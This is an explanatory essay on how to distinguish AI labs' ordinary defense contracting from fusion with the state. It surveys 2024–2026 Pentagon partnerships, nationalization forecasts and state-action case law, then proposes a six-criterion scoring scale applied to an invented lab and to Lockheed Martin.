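# How to tell the fusion of AI labs with the state from ordinary defense contracting

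## What fusion and ordinary defense contracting mean

In ordinary defense contracting, a company sells goods or services to a defense agency and keeps control of its own affairs. In fusion, the company stays nominally separate, but the state controls, or shares control of, its research, products, staff or operations. A company that sells the US military access to an AI model, on much the same terms as it sells to banks and hospitals, is a contractor. If military officials instead choose what the company researches next, keep its best model on their own machines and decide which engineers may work on it, the state is running a good part of the company, even though it may still have private shareholders and its old name.

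The difference has mattered in practice since 2024, when the leading US AI developers began working for the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025), the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons laboratories. Companies and officials call almost all of these deals "partnerships", a word that could describe either fusion or ordinary contracting.

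GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives staff access to AI tools, appears to be an ordinary sale. Google Cloud (2025) announced in December 2025 that the Pentagon had chosen Gemini for Government, a package of Google's models and cloud services, as the first product on the site, for unclassified work by 3 million civilian and military personnel. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Pentagon later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, so Google is one of several suppliers. Nothing in the announcements gives the Pentagon a say in what Google trains next.

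The extreme case is an outright government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a case in which the US government gathers all work on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across all mental work), into one project under its direct control. One possible legal route is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can make companies accept contracts for national defense and can control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. A president who used both powers might leave nobody outside the project able to train a leading model. A lab absorbed in this way has gone past fusion because it is no longer a separate company. Fusion falls between ordinary contracting and a government project, and it is harder to recognize because the lab still looks like a private company.

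### The basic terms

A frontier lab, or simply a lab, is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the four "frontier AI companies" to which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), gave awards in July 2025. The government's own laboratories, such as Los Alamos in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, are called national laboratories.

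A lab's most important possession is the file containing its model weights, the enormous set of learned numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most customers never handle the weights. They send requests to servers run by the lab or a cloud company, which can cut them off. Custody is physical possession of the weights and the practical power to copy, alter, run or delete them. A state with custody can keep using a model after the lab no longer wants it to, though it would still need the lab for the next one.

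However, government custody of a model's weights proves little about fusion by itself. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for download, and *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) described how IBM was bringing Llama to national security agencies in data centers that those agencies manage themselves. Holding and running the weights there gives the Pentagon no control over Meta's research.

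A classified network is a government computer network that officials have approved for secret information and cut off from the public internet. The Pentagon grades its systems by "impact level". GenAI.mil is cleared for level 5, which includes sensitive but unclassified material. Level 6 covers data up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to the news story *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. A lab cannot monitor a model on a classified network from its ordinary offices, so it needs staff with security clearances or has to take the customer's word for how people use the model.

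A contract is the legal agreement that sets what the supplier delivers and what the agency pays. Published figures can mislead because they are often ceilings. An award of "up to $200 million" limits what the agency may spend but does not promise that sum. The lab also doesn't have to sign with the government itself. It can go through a firm that already knows the procurement rules, an advantage that Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted when Anthropic did so.

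### The main partnerships of 2024 and 2025

- November 2024: Meta opens Llama to US defense agencies and to contractors that include Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril.
- 7 November 2024: Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company, announce that US intelligence and defense agencies can use Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud.
- 4 December 2024: OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril agree to work on defenses against drones.
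- January 2025: OpenAI agrees to install a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.
- 14 July 2025: CDAO announces awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI; OpenAI already had its own, DefenseScoop reported.
- 9 December 2025: The War Department (2025) launches GenAI.mil, with Gemini as the first of several models.
- 24 December 2025: The Pentagon and xAI have a deal to add Grok to the site, by the date that Grant gives in *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*.

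The entries differ considerably in how close they bring a lab to military work, and Meta's keeps the lab furthest from it. In Clegg's examples, other companies adapt the model. Oracle builds on Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI tunes it for planning operations and finding adversaries' weak points. OpenAI went further with Anduril. Axios's *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported a plan to train OpenAI models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, so that a system could detect, assess and respond to lethal threats from the air in real time. The models were to work alongside Lattice, Anduril's software platform, according to the press release in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). A lab that shapes a model around a combat task is doing more than selling a general product, but OpenAI's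 partner was another private company, and defense suppliers commonly work together.

### Who expects what

The debate over where such ties lead began before most of the deals were made. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab, offered this mainly as a forecast. In the scenario, models keep improving in visible leaps until something frightens Washington, such as an AI that hacks critical systems or proof that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs. Congress then pays for chips and power on a vast scale, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Aschenbrenner also thought the state should take charge, arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be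 a weapon on the scale of the nuclear arsenal, which no chief executive should command. Aschenbrenner added that private firms could not keep China from stealing the weights, and that firms in a race could not be relied on to slow down when safety tests gave ambiguous results.

Aschenbrenner predicted fusion but did not think the military would have to put the researchers on its payroll. The relationship might look like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the labs might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. One of the boldest predictions of fusion therefore says it could take the legal form of ordinary contracting, and an observer who checked only for a standard contract and private shareholders would miss it. No such project is publicly known as of December 2026, but the period the forecast covers has not ended.

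In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, argued that they expected soft nationalization rather than a single Manhattan-style project. Soft nationalization is growing state control over private labs through many separate policy measures, without a change of ownership. They sorted the measures into thirteen sets. Mild ones include reports on large training runs and one-off contracts. Stronger ones include permanent government liaisons inside the labs, security clearances for key researchers and government seats on the board. The list ends with share purchases and a full buyout. Cheng and Katzke thought a buyout unlikely because the companies are worth trillions of dollars, their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business, shareholders would fight in court, and the government could get most of what it wanted with less trouble. They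 described soft nationalization as likely but did not recommend it.

The concept is useful, but it doesn't make clear how little state involvement counts. Most large US industries have inspectors, licenses and government customers, and few people would say that the state has nationalized them. If a one-off contract already counts as a step toward state control, the term cannot distinguish Google selling Gemini to the government from a lab that has to follow government orders. The case against a full takeover relies heavily on cost and inconvenience, which would probably matter much less to a government that believed superintelligence was a year away.

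Others expect the state to move closer to the labs but disagree about whether to welcome it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) saw no credible way for light regulation to last once AI became important to armies and economies. They also rated a US national project as high in risk of war and of losing control of the AI. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments, arguing that it would be more legitimate and less threatening than a project of one company or one state. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued for public ownership, saying the two labs'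 models could then serve democratic values instead of profit.

By 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over limits on military use. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published after that dispute, argues that the contest is "no longer ownership but authority", meaning the power to decide when a model is ready for release, who may have it and for what. The essay describes government control growing in stages. The government first monitors the labs through reports and tests, then attaches conditions to some releases. Later stages bring secret development work, priority claims on computing power and dependence on defense customers. Seizure is a last resort, for a crisis or if all the earlier measures fail. The likely outcome, according to the essay, is a regime like the one for the defense industry, with private owners, security-cleared staff, mandatory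 reports and government priority in an emergency.

That comparison with the defense industry also weakens the essay's case. If the labs end up in Lockheed Martin's position, then much of what the essay calls soft nationalization is ordinary contracting for an unusually important product. The claim about authority is stronger, because a government that owns no shares but can stop a release has more say over a lab than one that owns a tenth of the stock and votes with management.

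The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects both "hard" and "soft" nationalization. By "soft" it means equity stakes and profit-sharing deals between companies and the government, whereas Cheng and Katzke use the word differently. R Street mainly fears that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches survive, and that firms would put their effort into pleasing officials. Its best historical evidence is a case of regulation without ownership. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the US airline regulator in the late 1970s, concluded that the agency had grown so protective of existing airlines that the only remedy was to abolish it. Companies can therefore influence the state too, and a fused lab might end up steering the government that was meant to control it. R Street also quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, who warned that nationalization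 would speed up a "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward".

### What hangs on the distinction

Responsibility is fairly clear when the Pentagon buys a product, because the maker answers for defects and the military for how it uses the product. It is also fairly clear in a government project, where officers answer to a president whom Congress and the courts can check. This is a strong part of Aschenbrenner's case. Responsibility is less clear when the state partly directs a lab. R Street cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that political meddling in state-owned firms leads to "unclear lines of responsibility". A partly directed lab seems open to the same problem. If the lab trained a model, officials altered it and the result helped pick the wrong target, the lab and the officials could each plausibly blame the other.

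A contractor can also refuse. When Anthropic relaxed some of its rules for government users, it kept its restrictions on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*. In 2026 the Pentagon complained that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military work. This objection has force, because officials answer to voters for such operations and a company's directors do not. But a company that cannot refuse a customer is hardly selling to it in the ordinary sense. A contractor that declines a job expects to lose the sale. Whether it loses anything more is probably better evidence than the refusal itself.

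The distinction also matters to lab employees. Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, signed a letter in the summer of 2024 protesting the company's work for military organizations, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit that meant to put safeguards ahead of speed. Employees of such labs did not sign up for defense work, but under ordinary contracting they can object to a deal, move to another team or resign. Aschenbrenner's project would subject them to extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and "reduced freedom to leave". Labs and the state have already moved somewhat closer in another way. The Cairo Review essay reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to help with cyber operations against China.

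Chinese analysts, the same essay reports, take the embedded engineers and the clash with the Pentagon as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a lab's private values. American analysts often assume that Beijing has effectively nationalized China's labs, although the essay finds no evidence that those labs are deeply involved in China's military industry. Such mistakes could be dangerous. A US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-style" AI effort in 2024, and the following year Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and co-authors warned that such a push "risks prompting hostile countermeasures", as Fortune (2025) reported. A rival deciding whether to sabotage an American data center sees the press releases and the engineers' postings, but is much less likely to see the contract terms that allow a lab to withdraw.

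## Six criteria and how to apply them

American and international courts have long had to decide when a private body's acts count as acts of the state. US courts do this to determine whether the Constitution's limits on government, such as the protection of free speech, bind a body that calls itself private. International tribunals do it to determine whether a state is responsible for what the body did. Someone watching AI labs has a different purpose but needs to look at much the same facts (money, supervision, appointments and orders), and the courts' decisions give some idea of which ones are important.

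### Tests that courts already use

Public funding alone does not make a contractor part of the government. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982) concerned the New Perspectives School, a private school near Boston for teenagers who had struggled in public schools. Cities and state agencies sent it nearly all of its roughly 50 students. Public funds covered at least 90% of its budget, and 99% in one year. After quarrels over how the director ran the school, it fired a counselor and five teachers, who sued, arguing that the state had in effect punished their speech.

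The fired employees lost. The justices held that a state is responsible for a private decision only if it forced or very strongly encouraged it, and Massachusetts regulators had shown little interest in whom the school fired. A state committee had to approve the hiring of counselors, but the majority thought that was not enough. It compared the school to companies that build submarines for the government, whose acts remain private even if the government is their only customer.

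Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, objected that the majority had considered the facts one at a time. He accepted that neither public money nor close regulation would be enough alone, but he thought they were enough together at a school that did a job the law assigned to the state. He also pointed out that a state that pays nearly all the bills can get its way by threatening to stop paying. That point is hard to dismiss, and it applies to any lab that comes to depend on the Pentagon.

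The Court reached the opposite result in 2001, in *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association*, ruling five to four that a private nonprofit's enforcement of its high-school sports rules was state action. The association had fined Brentwood, a private school, $3,000 and barred its football and boys' basketball teams from the playoffs for two years because the school had written to incoming students about spring football practice. Public schools made up 84% of the association's members, and public school administrators held every voting seat on its governing bodies at the time of the penalties. State education officials were nonvoting members of those bodies, and the association's staff could join the state pension plan. The majority called this "pervasive entwinement". Tennessee had deleted the rule that named the association as its sports regulator, but the Court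 found that the deletion "affected nothing but words".

A state can also create the company itself. Congress created the passenger railroad Amtrak by a special law in 1970, which said that Amtrak was not a government agency. Michael Lebron sued Amtrak after it rejected his billboard display for being political. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress's label did not settle the constitutional question. For free-speech purposes, a corporation is part of the government if the government creates it by special law to serve public goals and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Amtrak met this test, so the First Amendment bound it. In a second Amtrak case, in 2015, the majority again based its decision on who controlled the railroad and who benefited rather than on the label, according to a summary published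 by the law firm Steptoe.

The nearest rules in international law are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under Article 5, if national law empowers a body outside the state to use some governmental authority, the body's acts count as the state's while it is using that authority. One of the Commission's examples was a private security firm that guards prisoners.

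Article 8 covers people who in fact act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The leading case, which predates the article, is the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on the contras, rebels against Nicaragua's government whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses in general, because the evidence didn't show that Washington had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 a UN war crimes tribunal proposed a looser standard, "overall control", for organized armed groups, but the International Court kept to the stricter one in 2007.

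Under Article 5, if a statute empowered a lab to run cyber operations, the lab would be acting for the state while it ran them. Under Article 8, so would lab engineers who carried out an operation on officers' instructions. The rest of the company could stay private in both cases. Apart from the Amtrak rule, which covers the whole corporation, these tests mostly apply to particular acts. Marshall suspected that even the *Rendell-Baker* majority would have treated the New Perspectives School as public if it had wronged a student instead of a teacher. It therefore makes more sense to ask who takes each important decision at a lab than whether the lab "is" part of the state.

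### An American lab under the Chinese definition

The US government has a legal definition of fusion, but wrote it for China, whose policy of "military-civil fusion" joins civilian industry to military development. Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security may not contract with a listed company, and the Energy Department may not give it certain grants, loans and contracts.

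A company can be put on the list in two main ways. China's military may own or control it, or use it as an agent, or the company may be a "military-civil fusion contributor", a term the original law defines in eight parts. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, quotes the definition in full. The table replaces the Chinese bodies with American ones. This is only an exercise, because the law does not cover American firms and there is no legal finding about them.

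| What makes a Chinese company a "contributor" | Would the American equivalent describe a US lab? |
|---|---|
| It knowingly receives government assistance through science and technology efforts that military industrial planners began | Probably, if the lab takes a Pentagon research award. An ordinary sale is less clearly "assistance" |
| It has an affiliation with the industry ministry, including research partnerships and projects | Yes, if the Energy Department can stand in for the ministry. OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos would do |
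| It receives assistance, operational direction or policy guidance from the state agency for the defense industry | Guidance, very likely. Operational direction, only if officials run some of the lab's work |
| China's cabinet defines it as a "defense enterprise" | There is no close equivalent |
| It resides in a military-civil fusion zone, has an affiliation with one or gets assistance through one | Rarely. A data center on federal land set aside for AI would come closest |
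| It holds a military production license | Yes, if a facility clearance counts (a government finding that a company may have access to classified information) |
| It advertises on military procurement platforms, even private ones | Yes, like most companies that sell to the government |
| The secretary of defense considers it appropriate to include | Anyone could qualify |

A lab with one research award, one cleared office and a page in a government buying catalog would qualify on several grounds. Nearly all the parts describe contact with the state. Only "operational direction" and the separate route for companies that the military owns, controls or uses as agents clearly describe control.

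In 2024, Congress widened the definition again to include companies affiliated with China's army or with the commission that manages state-owned firms, as well as winners of a government award called "Single Champion", according to *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's ruling in a case brought by the Chinese drone maker DJI. The updated list that the Pentagon published in June 2026 has 188 entities, according to the Department of War's *DOW Releases List of Chinese Military Companies in Accordance With Section 1260H*. DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) describes their industries as ranging from semiconductors and AI to shipping and clean energy.

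The Pentagon now has to publish a reason for each company it lists. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives Alibaba's affiliation with the industry ministry as the only reason for calling it a contributor. It gives the same reason for Baidu, another developer of AI models. AVIC, a maker of military aircraft that the state owns and controls outright, is also called a contributor, so the label doesn't show how much these companies' ties to the state differ.

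DJI's case shows how little can count as "assistance". China's planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings tax breaks and cash subsidies. DJI said it had never received anything through that status, and that Volkswagen and Nissan held it too. The D.C. Circuit still found it reasonable to infer that DJI was receiving the benefits, and that this met the assistance part of the definition. It sent the separate question of whether DJI "contributes" to China's defense industry back for further review.

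Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, challenged the definition more directly. Export Compliance Daily's *US Defends DOD's Definition of Affiliation in Designating Chinese Military Companies* (2025) reported that the company wanted "affiliated with" to require effective control, which would have brought the law close to Article 8. The government opposed that reading, and the district court sided with the Pentagon in 2025. Among other things, the court accepted that a fusion zone is any territory the Chinese government has set up to advance the policy through economic activity, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). But in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reversed the judgment in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) because the Pentagon had not given Hesai notice of its evidence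 or a chance to answer it. The appeals judges did not rule on what the definition means, so its scope is still unsettled.

Criteria this broad don't help tell one American lab from another, because measuring by contact makes every lab that has sold the Pentagon a subscription look fused. The breadth is more reasonable in a list used to screen suppliers. A buyer who fears sabotage or espionage may prefer to exclude too many suppliers rather than too few. Contact may also mean more in China, where the law obliges companies to support state intelligence work.

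### The scoring scale

Each of the six criteria below concerns a decision. A score of 0 means the arrangement is usual in defense contracting. A score of 1 means it goes beyond what is usual, but the lab still makes the final decision. A score of 2 means the state makes the final decision.

| Criterion | 0: usual in contracting | 1: beyond it | 2: the state decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government say over research | The agency specifies and tests what it buys, and the lab plans everything else | Officials have a standing voice in the lab's general research, but the lab can overrule them | Officials choose the main research goals, or can order or stop a training run |
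| Custody of model weights | The lab or its cloud supplier keeps custody, or anyone can download the weights | An agency can run or alter its own copy without the lab's help or consent | The lab needs the state's permission to use or change its own main model |
| Exclusivity | The lab picks its customers within general export rules, and may build special versions for agencies | The lab must hold back a main model for a time, or reserve capacity, for the state's benefit | Officials decide who may use the lab's main models |
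| Security clearances | Staff on classified contracts need them and their colleagues do not | Nobody can work on the lab's main models without one, even on civilian products | Officials decide who may work at the lab, lead it or leave it |
| State equity | The state has no stake, or a passive one such as a public pension fund's | The state has a direct stake or a share of profits, with too few votes to settle anything | Votes, board seats or a special share let the state settle major decisions |
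| Joint command | Each side directs its own people, even in a shared office | Some people hold posts on both sides, or a joint body plans work that either side can leave | Officials give lab staff operational orders |

The research criterion concerns the work that a lab pays for itself. A company that depends on Pentagon research contracts will study what the Pentagon pays it to study, and under *Rendell-Baker* it is still a contractor. Custody depends less on where the machine is than on who holds the encryption keys and administrator accounts. If weights sit in a government building but only lab employees can open or run them, the score is 0. Exclusivity includes control over releases, because an official who can block a release is deciding who gets the model. Export licensing and safety rules that bind a whole industry leave the score at 0, but a power to approve each release, lab by lab,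 raises it.

Each criterion needs different evidence. For research, the useful documents are the statement of work and any clause that requires approval for projects outside it, but the best evidence is a training run that the lab changed or dropped because an official said so. For custody, it helps to know whether the agency's copy would keep working after the lab ended the deal. The dates on which other customers received a model would show any preference for the state. Job advertisements show fairly well which teams need clearances. Equity is the easiest to check, since listed companies must disclose large shareholders and a shareholder agreement sets out who can appoint directors. Joint command is the hardest, because companies often place forward-deployed engineers, employees who work inside a customer's organization to adapt and run the product, and from outside they look the same whether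 the company or a colonel assigns their daily tasks. It helps to find out who writes the engineers' performance reviews and who can recall them.

Conduct should count most in scoring, followed by contract terms and then announcements. Companies that announce a "partnership" are choosing a label, much as Congress did with Amtrak and Tennessee did with its sports rule, and the Supreme Court gave little weight to either label. Each score needs a date because one contract amendment can change it.

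"Unknown" is the right score when the deciding fact is secret and no public evidence points either way. Scoring it 0, on the theory that anything dramatic would have leaked, would reward secrecy. The D.C. Circuit faced a similar gap in DJI's case. The Pentagon had redacted its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defense industry, and its lawyers offered reasons from other parts of the file. The judges refused to accept those reasons in its place and sent the matter back to the lower court, which could read the classified version. Most people who study AI labs have no court that can read the secret evidence for them, but they can still narrow the range. If an agency clearly has a working copy of the weights but its powers over the lab's own copy are secret, custody is "at least 1".

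A score of 0 needs some positive evidence. Either published terms that leave a decision to the lab or a record of the lab making that decision freely is enough. With a stricter standard, nearly every classified contract would produce a row of unknowns and the scale would be useless.

### Strong and weak criteria

A good criterion gives ordinary contractors and fused companies different scores. In a made-up example, there are 100 companies of each kind, all doing secret work. If 95 of the ordinary contractors and all 100 of the fused companies employ people with security clearances, finding such staff at a lab raises an observer's estimate of the chance of fusion from 50% to about 51% (100 out of 195). If officials choose the main research goals at 4 of the ordinary contractors and 80 of the fused companies, finding that at a lab raises the estimate from 50% to about 95% (80 out of 84).

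No one knows the real proportions, but the order seems right. Clearances are the weakest criterion. Hundreds of thousands of contractor employees hold them because classified work requires them, and a clearance helps determine what a person may read without showing who runs the company. The criterion is informative only near the top of its range, where officials can keep researchers off civilian work or stop them from leaving.

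Exclusivity in its common forms is almost as weak a sign of fusion. The Pentagon often depends on a single supplier (one American shipyard builds all of its nuclear-powered aircraft carriers), which gives the company power over the state. Some suppliers have almost no other customer, which gives the state power over them. Both arrangements are old features of the arms business. A state's power to forbid a lab to serve its civilian customers is a stronger sign, since selling to the public is most of what frontier labs do.

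Say over research and joint command are probably the strongest signs of fusion. An ordinary supplier controls its own product plans and assigns its own staff, so official control of either is hard to explain as ordinary contracting. Custody is a sign of intermediate strength. A government copy of a model is weak evidence, as the example of Meta's Llama showed, but a lab needing permission to access its own model would be stronger evidence, because the lab would have effectively lost its main asset.

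A controlling equity stake held by the state is strong evidence of fusion, but the lack of one proves very little, because a state can direct a company it does not own. These rankings are guesses until someone tests them on companies whose status is fairly clear. Lockheed Martin, an ordinary contractor, and the nuclear weapons laboratories, which private bodies run for the state, can serve as benchmarks.

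### Does control matter more than ownership?

The Cairo Review essay claims that the contest is now over authority and no longer over ownership, which fits the legal cases fairly well. Courts treated the New Perspectives School as private even though 99% of its money came from the public in one year, and they treated the Tennessee association as public although it had no state shareholders. The International Law Commission's commentary to its articles similarly says that a state answers for a state-owned company's actions when the company is using governmental authority or when the state is using its ownership to bring about a particular result, but not for everything the company does.

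The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on compulsory defense contracts, supports the same conclusion. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that a president might use it to get much the same result as nationalization without taking over a company. The paper adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The Amtrak rule depends on the *permanent* power to appoint most of the directors, which usually comes with ownership. A contract covers only what the parties anticipated, and it expires. Whoever controls the board decides everything else, including what happens when circumstances change. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's well-known 1986 theory of the firm holds that ownership matters because no contract can foresee everything, and the owner has the right to decide what the contract left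 out. AI contracts are likely to leave out a good deal, because the next model may do things that no contract mentioned.

So the claim holds for any given moment but is weaker as a forecast. Whether the Pentagon directs a lab today depends on who gives the orders, and a 10% stake with no special rights mostly doesn't matter. The stake does matter for predicting where the lab will be in five years, particularly if it comes with an option to buy more or a right to name directors. This is why a score of 2 on equity requires decision-making power and not a set percentage.

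### Why the scores should not be added

Adding the six scores and calling any total above, say, 6 a fusion would be misleading, because the scores are only ranks. The step from 1 to 2 on research, where the state goes from being heard to being obeyed, is much larger than the step from 0 to 1 on equity. A lab with four scores of 1 would total 4 even though it still made every final decision, while a lab whose research the state directs could total only 2.

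The criteria also overlap. If a lab agrees to put a model on a classified network, it will need cleared staff, may have to give the agency a working copy of the weights, and may send engineers to help. Adding up the scores would then count one decision up to three times, under three criteria. Adding them up would also treat each unknown as a 0.

Marshall's objection to taking facts one at a time still has merit, though, and the *Brentwood* majority did consider the facts together. It wrote that no single fact is necessary in every case and that no set of facts is always sufficient. The scores are also best read together, starting with the strong criteria. Scores of 0 on research and joint command, with no 2 elsewhere, describe a contractor, perhaps an unusually close one. A 1 on either means that the state has begun to share decisions that suppliers normally keep, which is partial fusion.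 A 2 on research, custody or joint command is fusion in that area, and if the lab also cannot refuse or leave, it makes little sense to still call it a contractor.

The power to refuse and leave helps check the other scores. The scale records rights and decisions, so it can miss the kind of pressure Marshall described, where a state needs no formal power because it can threaten to stop paying. If a lab scores zero on the other criteria but suffers far more than the loss of a sale when it turns down a job, the scores missed some of the pressure on it. Several high scores, on the other hand, may be too high if the lab can turn down a job and carry on as before.

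Even an ordinary contractor is not entirely free to refuse or stop government work. Standard federal contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience, but the company must finish the job or pay for failing to. The Defense Production Act also lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, and it routinely does so for military supplies. The test should therefore be whether a lab can decline *new* work, let a contract run out, and keep selling to everyone else.

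If a lab has refused the government and survived, that is good evidence of independence. A lack of refusals is harder to interpret, because the lab may be unable to refuse or may simply like the work, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. A lab may also be legally free to leave but certain to go bankrupt if it does. Under *Rendell-Baker* such a company is still private, which seems right for deciding responsibility in court, but Marshall's view is probably a better guide to what the lab will do when an official asks for something.

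### A worked example

Larkfield is an invented lab with 900 employees and a general-purpose model that it sells mainly to banks and hospitals. Three years ago it signed a contract with a Pentagon agency. The agency runs a copy of the model on its own classified network, holds the administrator accounts, and can adjust the model under the license without asking Larkfield. Sixty Larkfield employees have clearances, and all of them work on that contract. A military officer sits on the committee that approves Larkfield's large training runs and can delay one for 30 days, after which the chief executive decides. The government owns 8% of the company in non-voting shares. Twelve Larkfield engineers work inside the agency, and a classified annex to the contract sets out who directs them during operations.

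Research scores 1, because the officer has a standing voice in training runs unrelated to the contract, but the chief executive can overrule it. Custody also scores 1, because the agency can run and alter its copy without Larkfield but has no control over what Larkfield does with the original. Exclusivity scores 0, because the banks and hospitals get the same model on the same day. Clearances score 0, because the other 840 employees can build the main model without a clearance. Equity scores 1. Joint command is unknown. The engineers' presence is compatible with a 0, but the annex could just as well put them under an officer's orders, and no public information settles which is true.

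Last year the agency asked Larkfield to train a model to pick targets for missiles. Larkfield declined, and the agency gave the job to a competitor but renewed Larkfield's existing contract on the old terms. This outcome supports the low scores. It also makes it less likely that the annex contains something drastic, though that is far from impossible. Larkfield is a contractor that has begun to make one kind of decision jointly with the state, and the officer on the committee deserves more attention than the shares, the clearances or the copy on the classified network.

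If one clause changed so that the officer could cancel a training run outright, the research score would rise from 1 to 2. The total of the known scores would rise only from 3 to 4, and the company's shareholders, customers and press releases would stay the same. But Larkfield would need an official's agreement to build its next model. Its refusal last year would also be out of date as evidence, because the agency would now have a way to punish another refusal.

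## Lockheed Martin as an ordinary defense contractor

Lockheed Martin builds fighter aircraft, missiles, helicopters and satellites, and few large companies depend so heavily on one government. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported sales of $75.0 billion for 2025 and a record $194 billion in unfilled orders. According to Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US stock market regulator, 72% of those sales came from the US government, including 63% from the Pentagon. The other 28% came from foreign customers, mainly allied governments, so the company sold almost nothing to American civilians. The F-35 fighter alone brought in 27% of sales, or about $20 billion.

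Lockheed Martin is owned by private shareholders and run by its own board and managers, so it makes a good benchmark for routine contracting. The test is slightly circular, because a score of 0 means usual defense contracting, and the company accounts for a large part of that. The interesting results are those where a literal reading of the scale would put it above 0.

### How the government controls a supplier

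Most of the government's power over Lockheed Martin comes through individual contracts. An agency specifies what it wants, companies bid, and the winner must meet the specification. In some negotiations the company must also disclose and certify its costs, and the government reviews the accounting and purchasing systems behind the figures. Pentagon auditors routinely check prices and performance, and can recommend that the company repay money. Work sometimes starts before the two sides have agreed on a price, in which case the government can set the terms itself. The company must then work under those terms unless it wins an appeal.

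The government can inspect contractors' work strictly. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes how the Navy checks technical documents for the F/A-18, a Boeing fighter. Two officials sample 5% of each delivery and return all of it if they find any error. They reject about 80% of deliveries because the company has wrongly marked who may use the documents.

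An agency can also skip the competition and negotiate with a single company, which is called a sole-source award. This usually strengthens the supplier. In a Pentagon survey of more than 200 weapons programs, cited by GAO, most of the justifications for these awards were that the government lacked the technical data, software or license rights another company would need to do the work. The Army had tried and failed to get unlimited rights to the data for its Stryker armored vehicle, and in 2024 it gave the manufacturer a sole-source support contract worth about $534 million over five years.

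The government can end almost any contract "for convenience", without having to show that the company did anything wrong. It then generally pays the company's costs so far and a profit on them, but not the profit expected from the rest of the job. If it ends the contract because of poor performance, it pays only for work it has accepted and may claim money back. Few commercial customers have this right, but it only lets the government stop buying, not decide what the company does next.

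Classified work also requires a facility clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for such work and cannot apply on its own. The company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. It then names a senior manager (usually the chief executive), a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats, all of whom need personal clearances.

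Officials also look at who owns the company. The company fills in a certificate about its foreign interests, which Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* describes as the main tool for finding foreign influence. A foreign-owned company can still get a clearance if it limits the owner's influence enough to satisfy the government. Once cleared, a company must keep reporting changes in its ownership and key managers, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. If it cannot protect secrets, the government can revoke its clearance or suspend its eligibility for new classified contracts. A company that no longer wants classified work can ask to give up its clearance.

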